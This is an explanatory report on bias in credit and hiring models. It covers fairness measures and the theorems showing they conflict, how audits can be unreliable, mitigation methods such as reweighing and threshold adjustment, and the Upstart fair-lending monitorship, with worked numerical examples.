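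In the experiment by Simson and colleagues, leaving out race, sex or both made little difference to disparity. This choice was among the ten most important influences only in combination with other choices, and each combination explained less than 1% of the variation. Removing race can also do harm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on a model that ranked applicants to a selective American university. Removing race from the model made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit, and made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants.

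Without the group field, a model may also be unable to fit groups that need different rules. The lender in the new-job example could judge 75% of B correctly if its model included the group field. However, applying different rules to different groups could be disparate treatment.

Equal approval rates don't prove that the proxies are harmless. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another. The two effects may cancel out in the totals while individuals still gain or lose because of their group.

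Deletion also makes bias harder to measure, because nobody can compare the errors of groups they can't identify. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, had no gender for 24% of records and no origin for 14.5%. Suppose an agency with 1,000 candidates has shortlisted 114 of 380 men (30%), 95 of 380 women (25%) and 60 of the 240 people whose gender it didn't record. If those 240 are half men and half women, the true gap could be anything from 16 points in men's favour to 8 points in women's. A company can avoid this problem by keeping protected characteristics in a separate file that it uses to test the model but not to train it.

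### Equally accurate models that reject different people

Many different models can be about equally accurate on the same task, which researchers call model multiplicity. Here are two candidates for the same 900 people in A and 100 in B:

| Model | Right in A | Right in B | Right overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 870 (87.0%) | 30 points |
| Model 2 | 792 (88%) | 80 (80%) | 872 (87.2%) | 8 points |

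Model 2 cuts the gap from 30 points to 8 without lowering overall accuracy, though it makes 18 more mistakes in A. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would see almost no difference between the models and might choose either.

Such pairs exist because some decisions are almost as likely to be wrong as right. If 100 applicants each have a 52% chance of repaying, approving them all is right for 52 on average, and refusing them all is right for 48. Two models can therefore make opposite decisions about all 100 applicants and differ, on average, by only four correct decisions.

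In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured how much simple retraining can reduce disparities between groups. They drew samples of 3,000 records from three public datasets, one of them on mortgages, and trained about 4 million models with different random splits of the data. The gap in selection rates between groups frequently varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5%. Most of the reduction came from the first 60 or so models, after which each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent on average. Renting the computing power for the whole experiment would have cost about $165.

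Lenders often train on hundreds of thousands of records or more, and Hays and colleagues expect less variation between models trained on that much data. Their results still show that a firm can't assume the first accurate model it trains is the least discriminatory alternative.

A deliberate search could in principle go further. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) calculated which borderline decisions to reverse to close the gap in selection rates with the least loss of accuracy. Closing it entirely reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point on two of three datasets and by slightly more than two points on the third. These figures are best cases, because the calculation allowed any pattern of decisions, including patterns that no ordinary training method would produce.

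Multiplicity also means that a person's result can depend on an arbitrary choice of model. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that a refused borrower may have grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. The number of people affected varies. For *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate models for a tool that Catalan prisons use to assess the risk of reoffending. Two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time, but about 30% of people received conflicting predictions. Most of these people were near the threshold. All the models had to meet the same extra conditions, including similar error rates across groups, which may have made them agree more than usual.

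Lee and colleagues found more disagreement when they compared finer scores. They trained one admissions model on a single year of applications and another on two years, and the models placed 73.2% of 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The university's admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Showing them the higher score raised an applicant's probability of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The results are also consistent with an effect of about one point, which would be substantial because only about 4% of the applicants the models disagreed on were admitted.

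An arbitrary rejection matters more if other companies use the same vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4 million job applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than would be expected by chance.

### Whether "the algorithm" is to blame

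Some researchers argue that bias comes from the data and the algorithm only passes it on. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles*, for example, attributes the bias in Amazon's recruiting tool to the training data, not the computation. Others say that model design also causes harm. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on the dispute, describes much of it as people "talking past one another". In 2020 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, quit Twitter during one such argument.

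Those who blame the data are right that these mechanisms depend on differences between groups. If A and B had the same distributions of features and outcomes, the same relationship between them, and plenty of records, the mechanisms above would produce little more than chance differences. Better design also can't reliably correct labels that reflect prejudice.

Model design and training contribute to bias, because disparities can change while the data stay the same. When Hays and colleagues changed only the random part of training, the gap in selection rates changed. Changing a decision threshold can also change disparities without altering any data. In the new-job example, the shared rule is wrong for three-quarters of group B, even though the records are accurate and the base rates are equal.

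Much of the disagreement is about what "algorithm" means. If it means only the arithmetic that fits weights to records, which usually treats every record alike, then blaming the data is nearly right. But the word can also cover the whole procedure, including the objective, features and threshold, which people chose and could have chosen differently. This broader meaning is more useful to a company, which controls its design but may not be able to fix its data. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises Hooker's argument that fixing the data requires a team to know in advance which characteristics matter and to have them fully labelled, which is rare.

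### What to record before choosing a model

A team should write down each of these decisions, try at least one alternative and compare the results by group.

| Decision | Alternatives to try | What to compare in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Equal weight per record, or more weight for small groups | Error rates |
| Model structure | One shared model or separate ones; different model types | Error under each |
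| Features | With and without each strong proxy | Accuracy and selection rates |
| Missing values | Median, dropped records or a flag | Records lost, and share flagged |
| Data split and random seed | Several of each | Range of disparities |
| Tuning and compression | Different stopping points; before and after compression | Change in accuracy |
| Threshold | A fixed score or a fixed number of places | Selection and error rates |

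The team should also decide in advance how much accuracy it would give up for a smaller disparity, and who makes that decision. Researchers asked lenders' fairness teams both questions for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). A team that decides only after seeing the results can set the limit to suit a model it already prefers. For individual cases, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) suggests recording how often similarly accurate models disagree about the same person, which would identify the applicants whose result depends most on the choice of model.

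The model with the smallest gap among the 60 candidates then needs to be tested on records that were not used in the comparison. Its gap was probably the smallest partly by chance, and is likely to be larger on new applicants.

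## Measuring disparities between groups

Whether a model passes a fairness test can depend on what the team measures. The example lender's decisions allow four comparisons between groups A and B:

| Measure | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants approved | 760 of 1,000 (76%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |
| True positive rate | Share approved among those who would repay | 700 of 800 (87.5%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |
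| False positive rate | Share approved among those who would default | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Precision | Share who would repay among those approved | 700 of 760 (92.1%) | 420 of 520 (80.8%) |

The lender looks harsher on B than on A by selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, but more lenient by precision. B's borrowers repay less often than A's, as if the lender had held them to a lower standard.

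### What each measure captures

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates across groups. It addresses the harm of shutting a group out of jobs, loans or places. A team can check it without outcome data, which helps when the outcome labels are unreliable. However, it ignores who would repay, so even a model that made no mistakes would fail the test when base rates differ. Even if the lender could identify every good payer, raising B's approval rate to 76% would mean lending to at least 160 people who would default. The lender would then earn 600 units on the repaid loans in B and lose 640 on the defaults.

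Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. It captures the harm to people who deserve a favourable decision and don't get one. In the example, 30% of B's good payers are refused a loan, compared with 12.5% of A's. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends this criterion where false negatives are the main worry.

Equalised odds requires groups to have equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro defined it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), along with equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. Under equalised odds, the rate of positive decisions may differ between groups only as far as the rate of true positive outcomes does, so a perfectly accurate model always passes. The false positive rate matters most when a positive prediction imposes a burden, such as when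 a fraud detector blocks honest customers' payments. False positives can also do harm in lending, where a borrower approved in error may be left with a debt they can't pay.

Calibration requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group. If the lender gives 100 people in A and 100 in B a score of 0.8, about 80 in each should repay. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that without calibration, the people using the scores have an incentive to treat the same score differently depending on the group.

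Calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision across groups, which researchers call predictive parity. The example lender's scores could be perfectly calibrated and still produce the precision figures in the table. Suppose the lender uses a threshold of 0.8 for both groups. Many of A's approved applicants might score 0.95 or more, while most of B's score just above 0.8. B's borrowers would then repay less often.

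A real lender can measure selection rates and, once its loans have been repaid or have defaulted, precision. Because of the selective labels problem, it can only estimate true and false positive rates.

### The four-fifths rule

American employers often compare selection rates by dividing the lower by the higher. For the example lender, the ratio is 52 ÷ 76, or 0.68. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and three other federal agencies adopted guidelines under which officials generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact in hiring. Under these guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers.

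Software vendors and researchers have since used the ratio as a general test of fairness. Raghavan and Kim object in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the rule was only a rule of thumb for deciding which cases to pursue. Courts have generally declined to treat it as the legal test, and a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

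The ratio is also a poor statistic. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer's rates differ by only half a percentage point, but it fails with a ratio of 0.75. The second employer passes with 0.81, even though its rates differ by 17 points and it rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as White applicants.

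The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. In another of their examples, two firms each hired 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67, but one had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had 10. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for disadvantaging men. The larger firm's figures are more informative but still not conclusive. By a standard test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time.

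The rule's official status is now uncertain. In June 2026 the US Department of Justice concluded that the guidelines were unlawful, and the federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its hiring regulations. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Employers would still have reason to compare selection rates after rescission, because the statute that makes them liable for unjustified disparate impact would remain in force.

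### Fairness to individuals

Equal group averages can hide unfairness to individuals. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of university admissions, where two applicants with identical grades and test scores should have the same chance of admission whatever group they belong to. Deciding who counts as similar is difficult. If one group had worse schools, for example, identical grades may not indicate identical ability.

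Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Changing the "sex" field in an application and running the model again tests only part of this. If a female applicant had been a man, she might not have taken a career break, and her income might have been higher. A full test needs a causal model of how sex affects every other feature, and the company usually can't tell from its records whether the causal model is right.

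### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over group measures concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. ProPublica compared false positive rates, while Northpointe compared precision. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already shown that several definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

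Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with a short identity. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The model produces p × TPR × N true positives and (1 − p) × FPR × N false positives. Dividing the second number by the first gives the ratio of false to true positives, which also equals (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives:

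FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

For the example lender, this is 4 × 0.0857 × 0.875 = 0.30 for group A and 1.5 × 0.238 × 0.70 = 0.25 for group B, as in the table. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ.

In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. If COMPAS had equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups, its false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS identified a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the White defendants who reoffended.

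The difference can still be harmful even when arithmetic explains it. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives longer sentences to defendants labeled high-risk. If the label adds two years and the false positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, defendants who would not reoffend serve nearly five months longer on average in the group with the higher rate.

The example lender faces the same conflict. If it had the same error rates in B as in A, it would approve 525 of B's 600 good payers (87.5%) and 120 of the 400 people who would default (30%). The precision of those 645 approvals would be 81.4%, compared with 92.1% in A. To match both A's precision and its true positive rate, the lender would have to approve only 45 of B's defaulters, which would give B a false positive rate of 11.25%, compared with 30% in A.

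Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR. The lender would then approve defaulters at the same rate as good payers, so its model would be useless.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people whose true outcome is positive, and the same average score for people whose true outcome is negative. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the outcome is perfectly predictable.

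Calibrated scores average to a group's base rate, so group A's scores average 0.8 and group B's average 0.6. Suppose that in both groups, people who would repay have an average score of m and people who would default have an average score of n. Then 0.8m + 0.2n = 0.8 and 0.6m + 0.4n = 0.6. The only solution is m = 1 and n = 0, so everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone who would default scores 0. The result holds for any scoring method, so replacing the model with a human assessor wouldn't avoid it.

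### What the theorems leave open

Chouldechova showed that groups cannot have equal precision, true positive rates and false positive rates all at once when their base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that their three conditions cannot all hold in the same circumstances. A company can still improve several measures at once. Suppose records of rent payments let the lender approve 60 more good payers in B and no more defaulters. The gap in true positive rates falls from 17.5 points to 7.5, the gap in selection rates from 24 to 18, and the gap in precision from 11.3 to 9.3. The gap in false positive rates stays at 5.

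Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need measures to match exactly between groups and may accept a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. They found, mathematically and in experiments on five real datasets, that if small differences are allowed, many models satisfy supposedly incompatible fairness criteria at the same time, even when base rates differ moderately. In their experiments, having fewer loans or interview places to give out could increase the number of such models.

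How closely a lender can meet all three criteria in Chouldechova's identity depends on the gap in base rates. With a five-point tolerance and no change to its decisions on A, the example lender can't meet all three. If it keeps the other two within tolerance, the best precision it can reach in B is 84.7%, more than 7 points below A's. If B's base rate were 70% instead of 60%, a true positive rate of 87.5% and a false positive rate of 25% would give a precision of 89.1%, and every gap would be within five points. The lender would still need features good enough to achieve those rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a tighter tolerance requires base rates closer to equal or predictions closer to perfect. That is consistent with Bell and colleagues' findings, which concern the looser tolerances that companies might accept in practice.

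Calibrated scores can still produce different error rates between groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a given score means the same probability in both. At a threshold of 0.5, precision is similar (73.1% and 68.5%), but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%.

Base rates may also change over time. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who respond to how an organisation classifies them. If lenders rarely approve people in group B, for instance, those people may have less reason to protect their credit records, so past refusals could partly explain why fewer of them repay. Recorded base rates can also be wrong. The COMPAS data, for example, count arrests rather than crimes.

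### What makes an audit unreliable

A measured rate is an estimate. If a company tests 50 people from a group and approves 52%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way. With 1,000 people it is about 3 points. Error rates need larger samples for the same precision because each is calculated from only part of the group. Among 50 applicants from group B, about 30 would repay, so a true positive rate of 70% has a margin of about 16 points.

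A fixed pass mark does not account for sample size. Ferrara reports that standard measures often flag differences in small groups that are mostly noise, while rigid thresholds miss real disparities in large ones. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes a conventional significance test for large groups and a Bayesian estimate for small ones, which gives a wider range of plausible values when there is less data. An auditor can also work out in advance the smallest gap detectable with a given sample, and report "too few people to tell" instead of a pass. With a million applicants per group, by contrast, a gap of half a percentage point is statistically significant but may not matter in practice.

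Testing one characteristic at a time can miss a disparity. An employer with 100 applicants in each of four groups might shortlist 70 White men, 30 Black men, 30 White women and 70 Black women. The selection rate would be 50% for men, women, White applicants and Black applicants, so separate checks on sex and race would show no disparity. Tests of combined characteristics, which researchers call intersectional, seem to be uncommon. Das and colleagues examined 204 public software projects that used fairness libraries and found that developers focused more on group measures than on subgroups and individuals.

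The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups, so 2,000 applicants would average 50 per group. Even if the model treated all 40 alike, about two would fail a test at the usual 5% level by chance. The auditor can set a stricter level for each test, or retest any disparities found in the first round on new records.

Many companies don't know which groups their customers or applicants belong to, and employers in the United States may soon have to record less of this information. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the workforce reports that large employers file by race and sex, and it plans a separate proposal to stop requiring employers to keep records for analysing hiring tests by group. If only some people disclose their group, they may differ from those who don't.

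Some companies therefore infer race or sex from names and addresses. Random mistakes in these inferences make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a tool assigns 75% of the example lender's applicants to the right group, whichever group they are in and whatever the lender decided. Among the 1,000 people it places in A, 750 belong there, and the selection rate is 70%. Among the 1,000 it places in B, the rate is 58%. The measured gap is 12 points, half the true gap, and the ratio rises from 0.68 to 0.83, so the lender now passes the four-fifths rule.

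Errors in assigning people to groups can exaggerate the gap instead if they are linked to the decision. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in B and 100 of the 1,000 in A live in a district where the lender approves 40% of applicants from either group. Elsewhere it approves 80% of A and 64% of B. The overall approval rates are still 76% for A and 52% for B. If a tool assigned everyone in the district to B and everyone else to A, the measured rates would be 74% for A and 40% for B, a gap of 34 percentage points instead of 24.

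Where the law permits the company to hold the information, the best check is to ask a random sample of applicants to state their group and compare their answers with the tool's guesses. If the sample showed that the errors were random and that the tool was right 75% of the time, the auditor could double the measured gap to find the true gap. The sample should be large enough to show whether the errors vary with the lender's decisions.

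### Choosing a measure from the harm

A team should first consider how a wrong decision affects the person it is about. The label "high-risk" leads to a longer prison sentence in one system and extra support in another, so the same error rate can measure a burden or a missed benefit.

| Harm at stake | Measure to compare | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| A group gets too small a share of an opportunity | Selection rate | Job adverts, outreach schemes |
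| People who qualify miss out | True positive rate | Loans, interviews, extra medical care |
| People who have done nothing wrong bear a burden | False positive rate | Fraud checks, bail |
| The same score means different risks | Calibration | Prices, or scores that staff interpret |

Amsterdam faced a difficult choice between fairness measures when it tested a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Equalising the share of honest applicants investigated in each group prevents honest people in one group from facing a higher risk of false suspicion than those in another. Equalising precision makes an investigation equally likely to be justified whichever group the applicant belongs to. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) treats several common measures as special cases of equality of opportunity, the idea that people's prospects should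 not depend on circumstances for which they bear no responsibility. People who disagree about which measure to use may therefore be disagreeing about which circumstances people are responsible for.

The outcome labels may reflect prejudice that true and false positive rates won't reveal, so the team should compare selection rates and check a sample of outcomes independently.

Comparing people in similar circumstances also helps, since a gap in approvals may shrink or vanish among applicants with the same income and debts. The features used for matching need justification, though. Matching job applicants on past salary, for example, would hide the effect of earlier pay discrimination.

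Before looking at any results, the team should write down its main measure, the largest gap it will accept and the number of people it needs to test. If the example lender is most concerned about refusing people who would repay, it would compare true positive rates and might accept a gap of up to 5 points. To measure the current gap of 17.5 points to within 5 points, it would need about 490 good payers from each group, which would take roughly 610 applicants from A and 820 from B. It should publish the other measures alongside the main one so that readers can see the trade-offs.

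### Objections to measuring fairness

One objection is that companies will build models to pass the test. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who find a difference in selection rates, remove the features that contribute to it, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. A model that passes can still produce a skewed ranking. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, but 35 of its 40 highest-ranked candidates are men. An employer that interviews only those 40 will see 35 men and five women, although the tool's selection rates are identical. Raghavan and Kim recommend keeping the tests but combining them with measures of accuracy, which developers can calculate from the outcomes in their training data. A company can also measure disparities in the employer's final decisions.

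A model can also satisfy a fairness measure even when its data are flawed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the groups' base rates. The result appeared fair on traditional measures, but evidence from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%. Companies therefore have good reason to seek evidence from outside their records, such as matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group.

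Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of measures is enough to certify a model as fair, because whenever the groups' data differ, the model will violate some criterion not on the list. But their proof counts any difference between the groups as a possible violation, including differences in income or debt that a lender may have good reason to consider. They also show that, under standard assumptions, the worst disparity a well-chosen checklist can miss shrinks as the checklist grows. A company can therefore rule out the disparities that concern it most, even though it can't prove that its model is fair in every respect.

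The broadest objection is that fairness is a moral question, which statistics can't settle. Chouldechova agrees, calling it "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Bell and colleagues say that choosing a measure requires conversations with the people the system affects. Das and colleagues found that developers using fairness libraries often struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own setting, a problem that adding more functions to the libraries won't solve. But people still need measurements to find the disparities to debate, as they did with the health algorithm that predicted cost.

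## Reducing disparities, and the tools for doing it

A team can try to reduce a disparity by changing the training data (pre-processing), the training process (in-processing) or the decisions made from the finished model's scores (post-processing).

### Before training: reweighing

Kamiran and Calders published reweighing in 2012. It leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more in training. Each record's weight is:

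weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Half of the example lender's applicants are in group A, and 70% of all applicants would repay. If group and repayment were unrelated, people in A who repay would make up 35% of the records. They actually make up 40%, so each gets a weight of 0.35 ÷ 0.40, or 0.875.

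| Group and label | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repays | 800 | 0.875 | 700 |
| A, defaults | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| B, repays | 600 | 1.167 | 700 |
| B, defaults | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |

During training, the algorithm multiplies the error on each record by that record's weight. In the weighted data, 70% of each group repays, so knowing someone's group no longer helps to predict repayment, and the model is less likely to rely on proxies for group. The lender needs group data to train the model, but not to score new applicants.

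Reweighing removes the difference in base rates, which may be reasonable if faulty labels make B's rate look low. But if B's true rate is 60%, the model will tend to overestimate B's chances of repaying and underestimate A's. A real lender also has outcomes only for the loans it approved. Weights calculated from the example lender's 1,280 approved applicants would be 0.95, 1.58, 1.08 and 0.65, in the order of the table, and would correct for a smaller gap than the real one.

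Pre-processing works with almost any training algorithm, but Ferrara notes that it often comes with no strong guarantee about how much accuracy the model will lose.

### During training: a limit on the gap

Constrained training minimizes a model's errors while keeping a chosen gap between groups below a limit. Fairlearn, a free software library, does this with a "reductions" method that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018. The method turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training runs.

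Suppose the example lender wants A's true positive rate (TPR) to exceed B's by no more than 5 percentage points. The method looks for a model that minimises:

error rate + λ × (TPR of A − TPR of B − 0.05)

Here λ is a penalty. The method trains a model, measures the gap, raises λ if the gap is over the limit, and trains again. A second penalty does the same for a gap in B's favour. The penalty changes how much each mistake counts. With 2,000 applicants and λ at 0.06, refusing a good payer in B counts as 1.2 errors and refusing one in A counts as 0.85. An ordinary algorithm that accepts weighted records can train with these weights, so the method resembles reweighing, with weights that respond to the measured gap.

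The result is a collection of models, and for each applicant the software picks one at random, with probabilities that keep the average gap within the limit. Two identical applicants could therefore get different answers, which would be hard to justify to the one who was refused. Fairlearn also has a grid search, which tries a range of penalties and returns a single model.

Adversarial debiasing, another in-processing method, trains a second model to predict people's group from the first model's outputs, and penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. Ferrara says in-processing typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but limits the team to particular kinds of model.

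### After training: moving the threshold

Post-processing changes the decisions without changing the model. Das and colleagues point out that this suits a company that can't retrain the model because it gets its predictions from an outside supplier.

Suppose the example lender's threshold is 0.8, and that 150 of the people it refuses in B and 40 of those it refuses in A have a 70% chance of repaying. It could lower the threshold to 0.7 for B alone or for everyone:

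| Threshold | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for both | 87.5% | 70% | 17.5 points | 480 units |
| 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 | 405 units |
| 0.7 for both | 91% | 87.5% | 3.5 points | 385 units |

Separate thresholds close the gap at the lowest cost, but the lender would then approve someone in B with a score of 0.7 and refuse someone in A with the same score, purely because of their group. The American law firm Relman Colfax says in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) that using protected status as a variable in a credit model is generally disparate treatment. A group-specific threshold uses that status just as directly, so it carries a similar risk even when it is meant to help a disadvantaged group. Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids this problem, but in this example it costs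 another 20 units and adds 12 defaults in A to the 45 in B.

Equalised odds is harder to achieve this way because both true and false positive rates have to match across groups. One threshold per group usually can't do this, so the method of Hardt, Price and Srebro may have to make some decisions at random.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many different models can be about equally accurate, so a lender can also train a large number of them and choose one with a smaller disparity. The lender uses applicants' group membership only to compare the models, none of which needs it as an input. Relman Colfax wrote in 2022 that, under American fair-lending law, a model that disadvantages a protected group could be illegal if a less discriminatory alternative would reasonably serve the same business need.

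The firm tested this approach on Upstart, an American lending platform whose model uses unconventional data, including applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, raised concerns that this disadvantaged people who had attended historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions. Upstart disputed the findings, but agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' average incomes. A 2020 letter from the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, separately required the company to test its model by group and research less discriminatory alternatives.

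The monitor first looked for proxies and found no evidence that any single feature acted as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, though some features could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older. Its method could not rule out proxies that the model created by combining features.

It then compared approval rates, treating a ratio below 0.90 as large enough to matter. Only the ratio for Black applicants was that low. To find alternatives, the monitor removed different combinations of features, changed the training settings and retrained the model many times. It focused on two candidates, which it called Model 2 and Model 4:

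| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, on Upstart's own scale | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which favours that model. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart run the same kind of search on future versions.

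### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart and the monitor disagreed about when an alternative model is accurate enough. The monitor calculated that the existing model's average error would vary by chance by about 10 points either way from one set of test data to another. It accepted any alternative whose average error fell within that range. Upstart instead tested both models on the same samples and looked at the difference between them.

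Suppose a model's error on five samples is 480, 500, 520, 490 and 510 points, and an alternative is 5 points worse on each. The first model's average error is 500, give or take about 7 points by chance. The alternative's average of 505 is within that variation, so it passes the monitor's test, but it fails Upstart's test because it is worse on every sample.

Upstart's method is better at detecting whether one model is really less accurate, because difficult samples raise the error of both models. But a real difference can still be too small to matter. The monitor found Model 2 essentially identical to the existing model at predicting defaults alone, though Upstart's measure also covers the risk that borrowers repay early. In a simplified experiment, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on later loans. That result needs caution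 because the monitor had used data from the later period to choose which features to remove.

When a fairer model is less accurate, a lender can judge the loss against the drop it already tolerates elsewhere. This is more practical than relying on a statistical test, which can't determine how much accuracy is worth giving up. According to Relman Colfax, some lenders set a limit, such as a 5% fall in a performance measure, and apply it both when deciding whether to rebuild a model and when judging alternatives. A lender that wouldn't rebuild a model over a 4% fall would struggle to argue that the same fall rules out a fairer model.

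The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), says Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It warns that a lender that insists on equal measured accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt a less discriminatory model, which could reduce testing to "window-dressing". Upstart said in a joint announcement that the monitor's approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The company developed its own search method based on adversarial debiasing, which it planned to use mainly when an approval ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor didn't validate that method. The public reports withhold the exact approval ratios, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was or whether it has narrowed. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called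 such gaps an "industry-wide challenge" driven by decades of racial inequities.

### What the software does

Several software tools measure disparities, and some also try to reduce them. The table follows Das and colleagues' 2025 descriptions, except for the entries on Amazon SageMaker Clarify and Aequitas's 2024 additions. Features change, so a team should check a tool's latest release before relying on it.

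| Tool | What it computes | What the user must decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360, developed by IBM | About 70 fairness measures, with methods for use before, during and after training, including reweighing | Which group counts as privileged and which outcome as favourable |
| Fairlearn, a community project | Group comparisons, the reductions method and threshold adjustment | Which gap to limit, and how tightly |
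| Aequitas, from the University of Chicago | Audits against a reference group; its 2024 version added methods for reducing disparities | The reference group and the acceptable ratio |
| Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a paid cloud service | Measures for the data and for the predictions, plus feature attributions; no methods for reducing disparities | Which column holds the group, and which measures matter |
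| Fairness Indicators, for Google's TensorFlow | Comparisons of model performance between groups | Groups, thresholds and measures |

A company that mainly needs an audit could start with Aequitas, while Fairlearn suits one that wants to set a limit on the gap between groups. AI Fairness 360 has the widest choice of methods, which makes it useful for comparing them but easier to misuse.

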